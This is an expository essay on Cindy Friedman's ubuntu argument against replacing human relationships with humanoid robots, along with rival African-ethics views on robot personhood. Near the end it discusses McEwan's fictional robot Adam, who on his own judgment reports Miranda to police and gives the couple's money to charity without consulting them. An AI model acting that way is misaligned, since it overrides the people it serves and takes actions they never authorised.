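# Cindy Friedman on replacing human relationships with humanoid robots: an ubuntu perspective

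## What is ubuntu, and what worry about robots does Friedman bring it to?

Ubuntu is a family of southern African ethical ideas according to which a person becomes a person through other persons. Cindy Friedman, a philosopher of robot ethics, uses these ideas to ask what happens to people who keep company with humanlike robots instead of one another. Friedman (2022), in *Ethical concerns with replacing human relations with humanoid robots*, starts with Chuck, a Texan in the 2019 documentary *Hi AI!*, and Harmony, a sex robot from Realbotix. Chuck shares his morning coffee with Harmony, talks with the robot by a campfire and takes it on a road trip, as people might when they are starting to date. Friedman asks whether it is morally troubling that Chuck has put a machine where a human partner might have been.

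Friedman wrote the paper as a doctoral candidate at Utrecht University. Her project was part of a ten-year Dutch research programme on the ethics of socially disruptive technologies, according to *Cindy Friedman*, a 4TU profile page from those years. Her thesis, *The Ethics of Humanoid Robots* (2025), collects papers on two main questions: how relating to humanoid robots as if they were human affects our dealings with them, and how it affects us. The 2022 paper bears on the second question.

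### Robots built to resemble people

Friedman defines a humanoid robot as one whose makers want it to look and act as much like a human being as possible. She locates it on a spectrum proposed by Sven Nyholm, one of her supervisors. At one end are robots with nothing human in their looks or workings, such as the Roomba vacuum cleaner. Pepper, a shiny white robot from SoftBank Robotics, is in the middle because it has a face, arms and a torso, but nobody designed it to pass for a person. At the far end is Sophia, from Hanson Robotics, whose lifelike face can simulate a range of human expressions, although the back of its head is transparent and shows the electronics. Harmony and the replica that the roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro made of himself also belong at that end. Friedman concedes that people would not mistake any of these machines for a human being, but her definition depends on what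 the designers are aiming for. Three years later, in *Artefacts of Change*, Friedman (2025) still described the humanoid robots of the day as fairly rudimentary.

Elsewhere, "humanoid" has a broader meaning. In *Social Robots and Society*, a chapter Friedman co-wrote, Nyholm et al. (2023) count Pepper as a stylised humanoid and refer to the "humanoid form" of the factory robot that Elon Musk presented for Tesla in 2021. Friedman's 2022 argument concerns only realistic humanoids.

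Friedman concentrates on humanoid robots because of anthropomorphism, the attributing of human characteristics to something that is not human. Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel, whom she cites, regard it as an evolutionary adaptation that helped early humans tell friends from enemies, recognise predators and form alliances with other tribes. Scholars traditionally looked down on the tendency as a bias or a category mistake, but social roboticists, who build robots for people to interact with in ways they understand as social, seek to exploit it. If a robot's face or movement is realistic enough, it reaches what Damiano and Dumouchel call the "social threshold", at which people experience it as another social agent and are disposed to respond accordingly, even if they know it is a machine. Speech, gesture and facial expression add to the effect, and people may become attached to the robot.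 Maartje de Graaf, whom Friedman also cites, writes that people can come to feel reciprocity and mutuality with a social robot even though the emotional bond runs only from the user to the robot.

In 1970 the roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that very realistic robots would provoke unease or revulsion, an effect he named the uncanny valley. If he was right, the most humanlike robots might be the least likely to draw people away from human company. Friedman responds in a footnote that studies of the effect have been inconsistent and that, on some accounts, the unease wears off with exposure. That seems a fair reply, though inconsistent findings do not settle the matter in her favour.

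People also grow attached to machines that look nothing like them. Nyholm et al. report that owners of Sony's robot dog AIBO in Japan held funeral ceremonies when Sony could no longer update the older models, and that people anthropomorphise chatbots, which have no body, simply because chatbots talk. Friedman accepts that such bonds form, but claims that the more humanlike a thing looks and behaves, the more likely people are to relate to it as they would to a human being. She focuses on humanoids because she expects the danger to be greatest there, though she does not suggest that other machines are free of it.

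### Crowding out

Friedman worries that humanoid robots will replace human relationships. She has in mind isolated cases in which someone interacts regularly with a humanoid robot and as a result interacts much less with other people. She thinks it a fairly remote possibility that robots would replace human interaction for the whole population.

The causal link in this definition matters because a widower who already saw nobody before he acquired a robot has lost no human company to it. Chuck is a less clear case than he first appears, because he has replaced a *potential* partner, and Friedman does not mention whether he now sees less of his friends or family.

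To explain how robots could replace human relationships, Friedman draws on the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who argues that people have limited time and attention for social bonds. Time spent with a robot therefore cannot be spent with people. In her later paper, Friedman collects reasons why someone might choose to spend time with a robot instead. A robot may allow behaviour that people would disapprove of between humans, it may offer a safe setting to someone with social anxiety, and its maker can customise it to come close to the buyer's idea of a perfect partner.

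Friedman lists others who raised similar worries before her. Robert Sparrow and Linda Sparrow, and later Amanda Sharkey and Noel Sharkey, feared that care robots would leave elderly people without enough human contact, which reduces stress and helps prevent cognitive decline. Jennifer Parks argued that the elderly might also lose relational autonomy, the kind of self-direction that people develop through their relationships with others. Sherry Turkle thought that robot nannies and carers offer only an illusion of companionship, which leaves people "alone together". John Danaher worried that robots will bring people pleasures they would otherwise have to exercise their moral agency to get, and so reduce them to passive recipients of what technology provides. Nyholm and Lily Frank warned that emotional bonds with sex robots may keep people from forming relationships with other humans, which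 they consider more valuable.

Several of these objections rest on what is good for the person concerned, such as health, company or autonomy. Danaher's comes closest to Friedman's own because it concerns people ceasing to act as moral agents. Friedman asks a slightly different question, whether a person can become morally *better* without enough human company, and she needs ubuntu to answer it.

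### Ubuntu and becoming fully human

"Ubuntu" is a Zulu word with no exact English equivalent, though it is usually translated as "humanness". Writers on ubuntu often quote the Zulu saying "umuntu ngumuntu ngabantu", which Friedman renders roughly as "I am because we are". Another common translation, which Hofmeyr (2025) gives alongside the first, is "a person is a person through other persons". This version is closer to the Zulu and better conveys the idea Friedman takes from the saying, that one becomes a person through other people.

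The word "ubuntu" has several meanings, and confusion between them has caused a good deal of argument. Gädeke (2019), in *Relational normative thought in Ubuntu and Neo-republicanism*, distinguishes three. Some writers use it for a worldview and a practice that they ascribe to African societies, especially precolonial ones. In politics, it refers to a discourse that grew out of the liberation struggles in Zimbabwe and South Africa, where people hoped to forge a new national identity around it. Philosophers use it for a concept they bring to debates about how one ought to live and act. Friedman places her paper in the philosophical debate and states that she will start from ubuntu without defending or criticising it.

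Some scholars doubt that ubuntu is a firm enough concept to start from. Bernard Matolino and Wenceslaus Kwindingwi, whom Gädeke quotes, complain that it "has become anything to anyone who so wishes to deploy it". In *Ubuntu and the globalisation of Southern African thought and society*, van Binsbergen (2002) denies that what academics, managers and politicians call ubuntu simply reports a philosophy that Africans have held since ancient times. He considers it utopian and prophetic, and sees a positive use for it on those terms. His objection is mostly to ubuntu as a description of the past. An ethical theory can be sound whatever its age, so Friedman could accept his history and keep her argument. The complaint about vagueness is harder for her to dismiss, because she has to say which ubuntu she means.

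Friedman uses the version of ubuntu that treats it as an ideal of good character. On this view, people become fully human by degrees, through developing certain moral traits and showing them in their dealings with others, not merely by belonging to the species. The South African ethicist Martin Prozesky lists ten such traits: compassion, deep kindness, generosity, friendliness, hospitality, gentleness, humaneness, empathy in the sense of taking trouble for others, toughness, and vulnerability. Friedman does not treat the list as complete, and it matters more to her that the traits appear in interdependent relationships between human beings. Saying that someone *has* ubuntu is high praise. She compares it with the Yiddish "Mensch", which literally means a human being but is used to mean a good one.

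Friedman draws on the philosopher Mogobe Ramose for her account of these relationships. Ramose sometimes writes ubuntu with a hyphen, "ubu-ntu", to show that being human and becoming human are inseparable. On Gädeke's reading of Ramose, ubuntu's basic demand is that people affirm their own humanness by recognising it in others and, on that basis, establish "humane relations" with them. Human equality, reciprocity and solidarity characterise these relations, together with a readiness to share joys, sorrows and goods. Friedman points out that Gädeke does not define the first three individually, but she builds on them because they are easy to apply to robots. Much of her case will therefore depend on what she takes them to mean.

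Augustine Shutte adds that people's deepest moral obligation is to become more fully human, and that they meet it by entering ever further into community with others. If he is right, withdrawing from other people is not a morally neutral lifestyle choice.

An ethics of this kind can sound self-absorbed, as if other people were a means to improving one's own character. Thaddeus Metz, who prefers to read ubuntu as a theory of right action, objects that the character-based reading ultimately gives fundamental moral worth to one's own good. Gädeke replies that Metz is judging the view by an individualist standard. If my humanity is bound up with yours, then developing it *consists in* relating to you well, and the relationship serves no separate private good. Shutte similarly insists that the goal is personal fulfilment but that selfishness is excluded.

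Gädeke's reply also helps to show what ubuntu could add to the Western worries. Friedman's 2025 paper takes up Shannon Vallor's idea of "moral deskilling", which holds that people acquire moral skills such as patience through practice and may lose them when technology removes the chances to practise. On that view, human company is a way to practise these skills, and people might in principle find another. But on Gädeke's reading of ubuntu, the relationship with another human being is part of the achievement itself, so nothing else could replace it.

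More broadly, Friedman contrasts ubuntu's communal idea of the human being with an individualist one in Western thought, which she illustrates with Descartes, drawing on Munyaradzi Felix Murove. This contrast is probably too simple. Gädeke warns against treating either tradition as uniform, and notes that the feminist ethic of care also gives relationships a central place. Friedman's own list of predecessors includes Parks, whose relational autonomy is hardly an individualist notion.

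### Two senses of "person"

*Artificial Intelligence and African Conceptions of Personhood* (Wareham, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of personhood. Threshold personhood is the minimum that gives a being full moral status and the rights that follow, such as a right to life. Western arguments about abortion are usually about this kind. Perfectionist personhood is moral excellence, which people achieve by degrees and can fail to achieve, and it is the more common notion in African thought. Describing someone as more or less human in ubuntu refers to this second kind. The language sounds ugly in English because people have so often denied others' humanity in order to mistreat them, but here it isn't meant to deny anyone's moral status.

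Wareham illustrates the difference with a story about President Kenneth Kaunda of Zambia, who puzzled his guests by remarking that Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, was "truly a person". Kaunda was paying her a great compliment, though in the threshold sense of "person" this would be an odd thing to say about a visiting head of government. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Akan Philosophy of the Person* traces the example to the Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu and adds Kaunda's own explanation that human individuals do not have personhood automatically but must achieve it, and that a higher achievement earns more credit.

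People who fall short of that achievement still keep their rights. Wareham knows of no one who has proposed that a human being must be excellent to have moral entitlements, and he notes that African moral theories impose strong duties to *help* people who have not become full persons. The Akan of West Africa, whose ideas are related to ubuntu but distinct from it, may say that a neighbour who shirks every obligation is not a person. Yet on Wiredu's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, every human being has an *okra*, an innate core that secures basic dignity and unconditional rights. High achievers gain further privileges and social standing. Another Ghanaian philosopher, Kwame Gyekye, objected partly because of this role for status. He argued that people are persons all along, and that what they acquire over a lifetime is character and reputation.

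Gyekye objects to the word more than to the ideal, and Friedman could answer him by speaking only of moral character. Her phrase "fully human" fits perfectionist personhood. If she is right that a robot cannot offer humane relations, Chuck may be missing some of the moral growth that only other people make possible. She is not suggesting that he has lost any rights, or asking whether Harmony has them, which is a question about the threshold.

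## Why does Friedman think a robot cannot help someone become fully human?

Friedman's answer is that moral growth takes place in relationships of a kind that a robot cannot enter. Friedman states this as two premises and a conclusion, then adds two considerations that turn the conclusion into a moral concern. In order, the steps are:

1. People become more fully human through humane relations with other human beings.
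2. People cannot have humane relations with humanoid robots.
3. So people cannot become more fully human through relations with humanoid robots.
4. People have limited time for social bonds, so time given to robots can leave less for other people and fewer chances to grow morally.
5. Ubuntu makes becoming more fully human an obligation, so it is morally concerning if robots crowd out human relationships.

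The conclusion in step 3 does not quite follow from step 1 as worded. If humane relations with people were one route to moral growth among several, a robot might offer another. Friedman rules this out in her discussion, where she writes that one can "only really" become more fully human through relations with human beings. But this raises a difficulty that she does not discuss. If only relations with *human beings* count, then the conclusion follows simply because Harmony is not a human being, and step 2 is unnecessary.

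Step 1 would be better stated as the claim that people become more fully human only through humane relations, whoever the partner is. That leaves open whether a robot could be such a partner. Friedman focuses mostly on that question, so this version is probably the fairer reading of her.

### Equality

Friedman tests robots against the three marks of humane relations that she takes from Gädeke: human equality, reciprocity and solidarity. She first asks whether a robot could be human in any sense. Robots plainly aren't members of the species, so she considers whether they have the capacities that, according to the philosopher Jeremy Waldron, make people one another's equals: the capacities to direct their own lives, to reason, to think and act morally, and to love. Harmony may behave as if it loves Chuck, but it cannot feel love. A robot may perform some tasks unaided, but it does not reflect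 critically on its decisions in light of an outlook on life. Friedman argues that robots do not reason, because rational thought requires self-consciousness, and that they lack full moral agency, partly because it requires reason.

She admits in a footnote that all this is contested, and that she relies on authors who deny robots these capacities because doing so lets her formulate her argument. She notes that Tshilidzi Marwala, by contrast, argues that machines can be more rational than humans, and that John Sullins defends the idea of robots as moral agents. Her claim that robots cannot reason seems the most open to challenge, since anyone who judges reasoning by its results will reject it, but her later steps depend much more on her claim that robots cannot love.

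She then gives several reasons why Chuck and Harmony are not equals. Harmony is not human, either biologically or in its capacities, and people designed it for their own use. It also lacks equal moral standing, the kind of equality that Nyholm and Helen Ryland think friendship requires. Friedman adds that this gap may be permanent if Joanna Bryson is right that robots will always be property. In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, Bryson (2010) writes that an owner can erase an embarrassing episode from a robot's memory, or switch the robot off without consulting it when he wants to go to bed early. Friedman grants that Chuck may never treat Harmony as a servant, but she thinks this would not make them equals.

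John Danaher takes the contrary view in *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019), arguing that robots can plausibly be "virtue friends", Aristotle's term for friends who share values and admire each other rather than merely finding each other useful or pleasant. Such a friendship is usually thought to require equality, which Danaher understands as having similar powers or capacities. He sees no technological reason why robots could not one day have these, but concedes that at present "we are their masters and they are our creations". Friedman limits her claim to current robots, so she and Danaher disagree less about Harmony than their opposing views suggest.

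They disagree more about what would count as meeting the conditions. In an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Danaher argues that it may be enough for a robot to *perform* as an equal who shares our interests. Nobody has direct access to a friend's inner life, he points out, so performance is the only evidence we have, even with other people. He thinks robots don't yet perform well enough, but that friendship with them will be possible once people can't tell their performances from human ones.

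Friedman does not answer this argument directly. She could reply that behaviour is our evidence for a friend's concern, but that we value the concern itself. Danaher's own essay gives this some support, because he says it is much worse to discover lies in a virtue friendship than in a tennis partnership, and behaviour can be a lie only if it misrepresents something beyond itself. Danaher might answer that a false friend's actions eventually give him away. That is often true, but it would not comfort someone who learned that a lifelong friend had felt nothing all along.

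Friedman's test of "human equality" is circular if it means equality between two human beings, because a robot then fails by definition. Her other reasons, that robots are owned and made for a purpose, are not circular but are weak on their own. Being owned does not show that something has a lower moral standing. Bryson notes that slaves are normally defined as people one owns, and enslaved people were their owners' moral equals regardless of the law. Being made for a purpose does not show it either, since couples have sometimes had children to help on the farm. If it is acceptable to own Harmony, that is because there is nobody there to wrong. This is a claim about what Harmony can feel and care about, which is also what the tests of reciprocity and solidarity are about, so Friedman's argument has to rest on those two tests.

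### Reciprocity and solidarity

Friedman objects that Harmony can answer Chuck and imitate affection but has no capacity to care for him. Chuck may come to care for Harmony, but he gets only simulated behaviour in return. Friedman allows that a person can show "other-regarding" traits, such as care, towards a robot. This care is real, but it does not amount to the interdependent relationship that ubuntu requires.

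Friedman's argument depends on a demanding idea of reciprocity, in which each party is concerned for the other. Nyholm et al. quote a common, weaker definition of reciprocity as trying to repay in kind what another person has provided. A robot could meet that definition by exchanging favours, and many roboticists want to build robots that do. But the same chapter also cites Aimee van Wynsberghe, who argues that a robot cannot truly reciprocate and that feigning reciprocity to win acceptance bases the relationship on deception. Similarly, Hornsby (2025), in *Can humans be friends with social robots?*, works from Aristotle instead of ubuntu and concludes that existing robots cannot be our friends, because friendship needs mutual love and mutual recognition.

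Others doubt that the inner feeling matters so much. Prescott and Robillard (2020), in *Are friends electric?*, point to a Buddhist conception of friendship built around duties to be generous, speak kindly, improve the other's welfare, and show reciprocity, impartiality and honesty. They observe that humans find it hard to act this way all the time, whereas engineers can program a robot to do so. But if Friedman is right that moral growth depends on mutual concern, a robot with those habits would at most be pleasant to live with.

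The human may not reciprocate either. In one experiment in *How human are our machines?*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Amsterdam, people did not return a robot's help, even when the robot had a face. Harmony's realism goes far beyond having a face, so we can infer little about Chuck from this result. But it is a reason not to assume that people will treat a helpful machine as they would a helpful neighbour.

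Friedman takes from Thaddeus Metz the idea that solidarity requires "attitudes such as affections and emotions being invested in others". Chuck can invest emotions in Harmony if he identifies with it as human, but Harmony has none to invest in him. Friedman adds that solidarity needs mutual understanding, and asks how something that is not human could understand what it means to be human well enough to identify with Chuck *as* a human being.

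The point about missing emotions largely repeats the one about reciprocity. *Rethinking Remote Work, Automated Technologies, Meaningful Work and the Future of Work* suggests a way to make solidarity a separate test. In its example, a robot covers for a colleague who is ill or tired. The colleague can never return the favour, because the robot has no interests and nothing can go badly for it. Solidarity between people often means giving something up to stand by someone. If Chuck fell on hard times, Harmony would stay with him but would give up nothing to do so.

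Friedman treats each test as pass or fail, which is a little odd in an ethics where people become human by degrees. Ryland argues in *It's Friendship, Jim, but Not as We Know It* that some degree of friendship with social robots is possible now. If humane relations also came in degrees, Chuck's life with Harmony might contribute a little to his moral growth. But well-mannered behaviour would have to count for something without any concern behind it, because on Friedman's account Harmony returns no care at all.

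### People who cannot reciprocate

If Friedman's tests rule out a relationship with the robot Harmony because it cannot reciprocate, they also seem to rule out some relationships between humans. A newborn baby cannot fully return its father's concern, and a woman with advanced dementia may no longer recognise the daughter who feeds her. Yet in an ethics of compassion and "taking trouble for others", looking after them should count as a way to grow morally.

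Friedman does not raise this difficulty about reciprocity. Prescott and Robillard come close when they criticise the Aristotelian ideal of friendship. It troubles them that the ideal treats any inequality as a defect, since many important relationships, including the care of vulnerable people, do not fit it easily. Relationships with companion animals do not fit it either, though many people see their bond with a dog as a model of loyalty.

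Friedman considers a related objection, that some human beings lack the capacities on Waldron's list or have them to different extents. She replies, following Nyholm and Lily Frank, that human beings share organic features that enable them at least to develop these capacities, while robots lack such features. This reply works quite well for the baby, but less well for the woman with dementia, who developed the capacities long ago and will not regain them, or for someone born with a disability so severe that they will never develop them. Replying that these people still belong to a species whose members typically develop such capacities would again base the argument on species membership.

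The reply explains why the woman with dementia is human, which nobody should doubt, but not how her relationship with her daughter can be reciprocal now. This matters because Friedman's objection to robots is that they do not return people's feelings in the present.

Friedman could respond in two ways, neither of which is in her paper. She could spread reciprocity over time and across a community. The mother once fed the daughter, the baby may one day look after his father, and whoever cares for a stranger today may need a stranger's care later, but Harmony takes no part in such exchanges. Alternatively, she could drop the strict requirement of reciprocity and require only someone whose life can go better or worse. Babies and people with advanced dementia can be frightened or comforted, and they often respond to kindness with a smile or a tighter grip, whereas Harmony cannot be comforted.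 The second response seems more convincing, because it doesn't make a person's claim to care depend on what they have given or will give. But it would also include dogs, which Friedman might not welcome, since she thinks that people become human through one another.

### Robots that bring people together

Friedman discusses the objection that robots may help people to become fully human *indirectly*. Her main example is Kaspar, a robot designed to make autistic children more open to interacting with other people. A child who practises with Kaspar may have more humane relations when older. Neil McArthur suggests that sex robots might help people who have suffered sexual trauma by giving them safe, controlled experiences, and David Levy proposes a similar use for people with "psychosexual hang-ups". Prescott and Robillard describe a study in a community of older adults where robots prompted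 conversations between residents and drew them into the shared space.

Friedman accepts that robots may do all this but says her argument still holds. The robot teaches a skill or starts a conversation, but the moral growth happens afterwards, between people. She and her co-authors restated the argument in 2023, writing that people cannot become fully human "through relations with robots alone".

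The reply is sound, but it narrows her conclusion. A bus that takes a man to visit his sister doesn't make him a better brother either, yet he might never see her without it. In the same way, a robot can help someone become fully human, in the ordinary sense of "help", if it leads them to other people. She denies only that keeping company with a robot could itself count as becoming fully human. A particular robot may lead someone towards people or away from them. Friedman reports that Kaspar's own developers worry that children may find the robot more comfortable than people and become less open to communicating with other people.

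Danaher's essay suggests a use for robots that does well by Friedman's own standards. He argues that friends find it hard to be equals when one depends on the other for care. If a robot provided some of that care, the two friends might be more equal. The robot wouldn't have to be anyone's friend or look human.

### Limited time and the duty to grow

The first three steps do not show that Chuck is doing anything worrying, since many harmless activities, such as gardening, are not humane relations either. To raise a moral concern, Friedman needs to show that he is giving something up. She uses Bryson's point that people have limited time, for which Bryson cites the anthropologist Robin Dunbar. Bryson fears that people increasingly satisfy their drive to socialise with safer substitutes. She lists radio, television and computer games, each closer to real company than the last, and a companion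 robot would continue the series.

Although time is finite, time spent with a robot does not necessarily come from time with people. An evening with a robot may replace an evening of television. Bryson's own method of accounting allows for this, because it includes what else the person gave up and whether the exchange was worth it, both for that person and for anyone neglected as a result. Friedman likewise concludes only that there is less opportunity for moral growth if robots crowd out human relationships. Even then, much depends on which relationships disappear, since someone who spends less time with a violent partner loses human company but hardly a humane relationship.

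The last step of Friedman's argument rests on the obligation that Shutte describes, to enter "more and more deeply into community with others". Friedman argues that replacing people with robots takes someone out of that community and so prevents them from meeting the obligation. This makes her objection stronger than a complaint that Chuck is missing out on something good, but it may also apply too widely. "More and more deeply" has no upper limit, so a novelist who shuts herself away for a year would seem to fall short as well. Friedman could say that solitude is compatible with the duty as long as one comes back from it. Then a robot would be troubling only when it keeps someone away for long or makes returning harder, and she would need to say how much human company is enough, which she does not do.

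Steps 4 and 5 have little force for someone with no human company to lose, such as the widower who already saw nobody. If step 3 is right, a robot will not make him more fully human, but it may make him less lonely. Bryson strongly opposes treating robots as companions, but she concedes that becoming emotionally engaged with one may benefit some people, and notes that isolated elderly people are healthier with a dog. Prescott and Robillard see a *prima facie* case for exploring what robots could do for the socially isolated. Hornsby allows that "quasi-friendships" with robots may have significant value for some people, though less than human friendships.

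Even so, ubuntu may support a point about the widower that these authors don't make. If people become human through one another, his isolation is also a failing of the relatives and neighbours who don't visit. A robot in his living room could make it easier for them to stay away without feeling guilty. Danaher's essay suggests that this problem would exist without robots, because people already avoid the elderly when their needs are unpleasant to deal with. Both points can be true, and in either case the widower has done nothing wrong by switching the robot on.

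### If robots could care

Friedman repeatedly limits her claims with words such as "currently". She mentions research that aimed to reverse-engineer the human brain, including the EU's Human Brain Project as its founders conceived it. She allows that success might produce robots whose capacities nobody could distinguish from ours, but leaves aside whether such robots would count as human.

This possibility would show whether Friedman's conclusion relies on biology or on capacities such as caring. If Harmony could care about Chuck and had interests of its own, her argument from reciprocity would fail, and so would most of her argument from solidarity. Her only remaining reason would be that Harmony is not biologically human, and she would have to explain why biology matters so much once the capacities are the same. If she relies on the capacities instead, her conclusion holds only until robots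 have them, and nobody knows when that will be.

Equality might become a more serious obstacle at that point. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Against the Possibility of AI-Human Friendship* argues that if AIs acquired attitudes such as care and good intentions, they would be slaves to humans, and that good friendship is incompatible with slavery. Owning Harmony is acceptable only as long as Harmony cannot mind being owned. Bryson would avoid the situation, since she thinks it would be wrong to build robots that we owe the same treatment as persons.

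### Care over design and use

Friedman asks people to think carefully about how they design humanoid robots and where in society they advocate using them, and to keep up their relationships with one another. She does not call for a ban, writing that this is "not an all or nothing scenario". Her argument would not support one, because she accepts that a robot like Kaspar may lead a child towards other people.

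Friedman keeps to this position in her later work. In their 2023 chapter, she and her co-authors call for a "more moderate approach" than that of Bryson, who would restrict designers to robots that serve purely as tools. They suggest, for example, warning systems that tell people what a particular robot can and cannot do. Such a warning might help a buyer who believes that the machine loves him, but it would do less for Chuck if he already knows that Harmony feels nothing and prefers its company anyway. In her 2025 paper, Friedman explains that she wants people to take this care early because a technology's bad effects are hard to undo once it is entrenched.

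## Do other philosophers who draw on African ethics agree?

Several philosophers who start from the same African ideas are more open to robots than Friedman is. They ask whether a robot could be a person. Friedman asks a different question, but their answers are relevant to her claim that people cannot have humane relations with robots.

### Metz's test for moral status

Wareham argues that AI could count as persons under an African account of threshold personhood, the kind that carries full moral status. Like Friedman, he applies a theory without defending it, and he does not claim that anyone will ever build such AI.

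Wareham first rejects the view that only members of the human species can be persons. It would exclude even a machine that thought and felt exactly as we do, which he finds arbitrary. It also can't explain why doctors should save a conscious patient before a baby born without a brain, since both are human.

He turns instead to Thaddeus Metz, who bases moral status on two capacities. A being can be a *subject* of communal relationships if it can think of itself and others as a "we", work with them towards shared ends, sympathise with them and be glad when their lives go well. It can be an *object* of them if typical human beings could include it in their "we", share its goals, sympathise with it, and harm or benefit it. A rock is neither, and a wild animal is usually only an object. For example, people watching a nature documentary may sympathise with a gorilla without the gorilla sympathising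 with them. Persons are the beings with the strongest capacities for both.

Metz also ranks a human being with severe dementia above an animal with similar abilities, because people identify much more readily with another human. Wareham raises the worry that if status depends on how easily others identify with someone, a badly disfigured man might count for less than a handsome one. Metz says that only large differences in our ability to identify with others affect status, and Wareham doesn't pursue the worry further.

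Friedman takes her test of solidarity from Metz's account of what makes something a subject of a communal relationship. His account of what makes something an object of one could also help her. It would let her count a daughter's care for her mother with dementia as solidarity, because the daughter can still benefit her mother, while excluding the robot Harmony, which nobody can benefit.

### Could a machine be a subject?

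Wareham asks us to suppose that researchers reverse-engineer the human brain and produce machines that behave just like people. These machines would seem to enjoy our company and to be pleased when we do well. The obvious objection comes from the philosophers Ned Block and John Searle, who hold that a computer manipulating symbols by rules only simulates understanding. If so, its sympathy would be simulated too. Wareham does not try to settle that debate. He notes that some future AI may be partly or wholly organic, in which case the objection might not apply, and he gives two replies to the objection as it applies to machines.

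His first reply is that wrongly denying moral status is worse than wrongly granting it. Refusing to recognise enslaved people and women as equals was a far worse error than exalting cats, as the ancient Egyptians did. A machine that appears to be a subject should therefore get the benefit of the doubt.

This is reasonable when wrongly giving a machine the benefit of the doubt would do little harm. The harm is great if a firefighter rescues an unfeeling machine and leaves a man behind, though Wareham's presumption holds only "other things being equal". Caution also affects only how we should treat a machine, not how likely the machine is to care. If Chuck gave Harmony the benefit of the doubt, he would have a reason not to mistreat it, but Harmony would be no more likely to care about him.

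Wareham's second reply is that nobody could build a convincing fake. He quotes Mark Bedau, who calculated that an unthinking device able to pass for human in conversation would have to store more pieces of information than there are elementary particles in the universe. Wareham expects that faking moral responses would take at least as much storage. He concludes that if a machine consistently passes our tests, it is far more reasonable to think its responses are genuine than faked.

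Bedau's number is so large because the device he describes stores an answer for everything anyone might say. Even with only ten choices for each word, there would be 10^100 possible hundred-word exchanges, far more than the number of particles in the observable universe, which physicists usually put at around 10^80.

Nyholm et al. explain that language models compute which words are most likely to come next, based on a huge amount of human language. A model does not rely on stored phrases, so it can write a consoling reply to a message nobody has written before, and it runs on hardware that companies already own. Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, found the company's LaMDA so convincing that he publicly declared it a sentient person who should have rights. Other commentators took his transcripts as a sign that such systems will increasingly confuse their users.

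Wareham's second reply fails because a machine can respond convincingly without being either a giant phrasebook or a being that cares. This does not prove that language models feel nothing, and producing good answers on so many subjects may even count as understanding. But sympathy means caring how someone else's life goes, and the amount of storage a giant phrasebook would need is not evidence that a machine cares.

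Wareham adds that humans have evolved to detect fakes, but we evolved that ability among other living things, not among products that companies test on us until they work. *Dangerous liaisons* (2025) makes the related argument that because developers design social AI to evoke moral responses, we cannot take the appearance of a moral relationship at face value and need further grounds for deciding when it confers status.

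Wareham has less trouble showing that a machine could be an object of communal relationships. Viewers feel for the robots in *Chappie* and *Westworld*, and people already treat real robots as companions. An object need not respond, so it doesn't matter if these feelings go unreturned. But being an object counts towards personhood only for machines that are already subjects, and Wareham claims no more than that. Nyholm et al., who include Friedman, summarise his view more loosely, as if robots could become persons simply because we treat them as persons and welcome them, which is not enough on Metz's test.

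At the end of his chapter, Wareham suggests that if such beings came to exist, welcoming them into communal relationships may be "a condition of our own personhood" in the perfectionist sense. Turning them away might then stunt people's moral growth, which is the harm Friedman fears from keeping company with robots.

Friedman and Wareham can be reconciled if her objection is that robots cannot care. Chuck does not grow by welcoming Harmony, because there is nobody there to welcome. Someone who rejected a machine that really did care about them would lack hospitality and compassion, both of which are on Prozesky's list of ubuntu traits. The two views contradict each other only if Friedman insists that the other party be biologically human.

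### Klara and Adam

Jecker, Atuire and Ajei (2022), in *The Moral Standing of Social Robots*, go further than Wareham, because they do not require a robot to feel anything. They build their case on two novels. In Kazuo Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun*, Klara is an "artificial friend" to Josie, a seriously ill girl. A scientist hopes Klara could become Josie if the girl died. Klara comes to believe that this would have failed, because what was special about Josie was "inside those who loved her", not inside Josie herself.

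The second novel is Ian McEwan's *Machines Like Me* (his name is given as McKeown in the paper). Adam, a sentient, brilliant and strictly principled robot, lives with a couple, Charlie and Miranda. He discovers that Miranda once lied under oath to convict the man who had raped her closest friend, and he reports her. He also gives the money he has earned for the couple to charity. Charlie destroys him with a hammer. Miranda goes to prison, which disrupts the couple's plan to adopt a small boy.

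Jecker and her co-authors conclude that Klara is a person and Adam is not. On their reading of ubuntu, a person must be able to commune with human beings and must show pro-social virtues such as loyalty and generosity. These two conditions are enough, so a person need not be sentient. Adam is sentient and can reason, but this does not make up for his failure to fit into a human community. Jecker and her co-authors note that Kantians would count Adam as a person because he can reason morally, and utilitarians would because he can suffer.

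Jecker and colleagues conflate the two senses of "person". They define a person as a being with high moral status, often including a right to life, but make that status depend partly on how well someone relates to others. They say many African thinkers hold that human beings can fail to achieve personhood "and consequently lack full moral status". Wareham wrote a year earlier that he knew of nobody who made moral entitlements depend on excellence, but Jecker and colleagues come close to doing so. Following Kwame Gyekye, they add that we still owe certain conduct to a human being who is not a person. Even so, a newborn who has had no chance to be generous would seem to rank below a sociable machine.

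Their rule for emergencies avoids the worst consequences. If we could save only Klara or Josie, they say, we should save Josie, other things being equal, because we are human and have a special tie to other humans, which visitors from another planet would not share. They would say the same of "Klara-Q+", an imagined robot that relates to people better than any human could. They see this preference among American soldiers in Iraq, who gave medals and funerals to bomb-disposal robots but still sent them into danger in place of people. They choose humans "for now" and concede that "today's robots are not like Klara", and nothing in their paper implies that Harmony is a person.

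John-Stewart Gordon replied to their account in *The African Relational Account of Social Robots: a Step Back?* (2022). He argued that Adam was right to report a lie told under oath and was clearly a person, so a framework that excludes him must be "deeply wrong". He also found it arbitrary to prefer a human to a robot that scores equally well as a person.

In *Two Steps Forward* (2022), Jecker and her co-authors answer that Miranda lied out of loyalty to her friend and concern that the man would rape again, whereas Adam deliberately brought grief on his family without first talking it over with them. (They also call the man a murderer, although by their own earlier account the friend killed herself.) They repeat that the preference for humans rests on our relationship to one another, not on species as such.

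Their criticism of Adam's conduct is fair, but Gordon has the stronger argument about Adam's status. A son who reports his mother to the police without warning her may be a bad son, but nobody would think he had forfeited his right to life. Jecker and her co-authors seem to find this point somewhat persuasive themselves, since they say Charlie was wrong to attack Adam and that every being with a place in a community deserves some respect.

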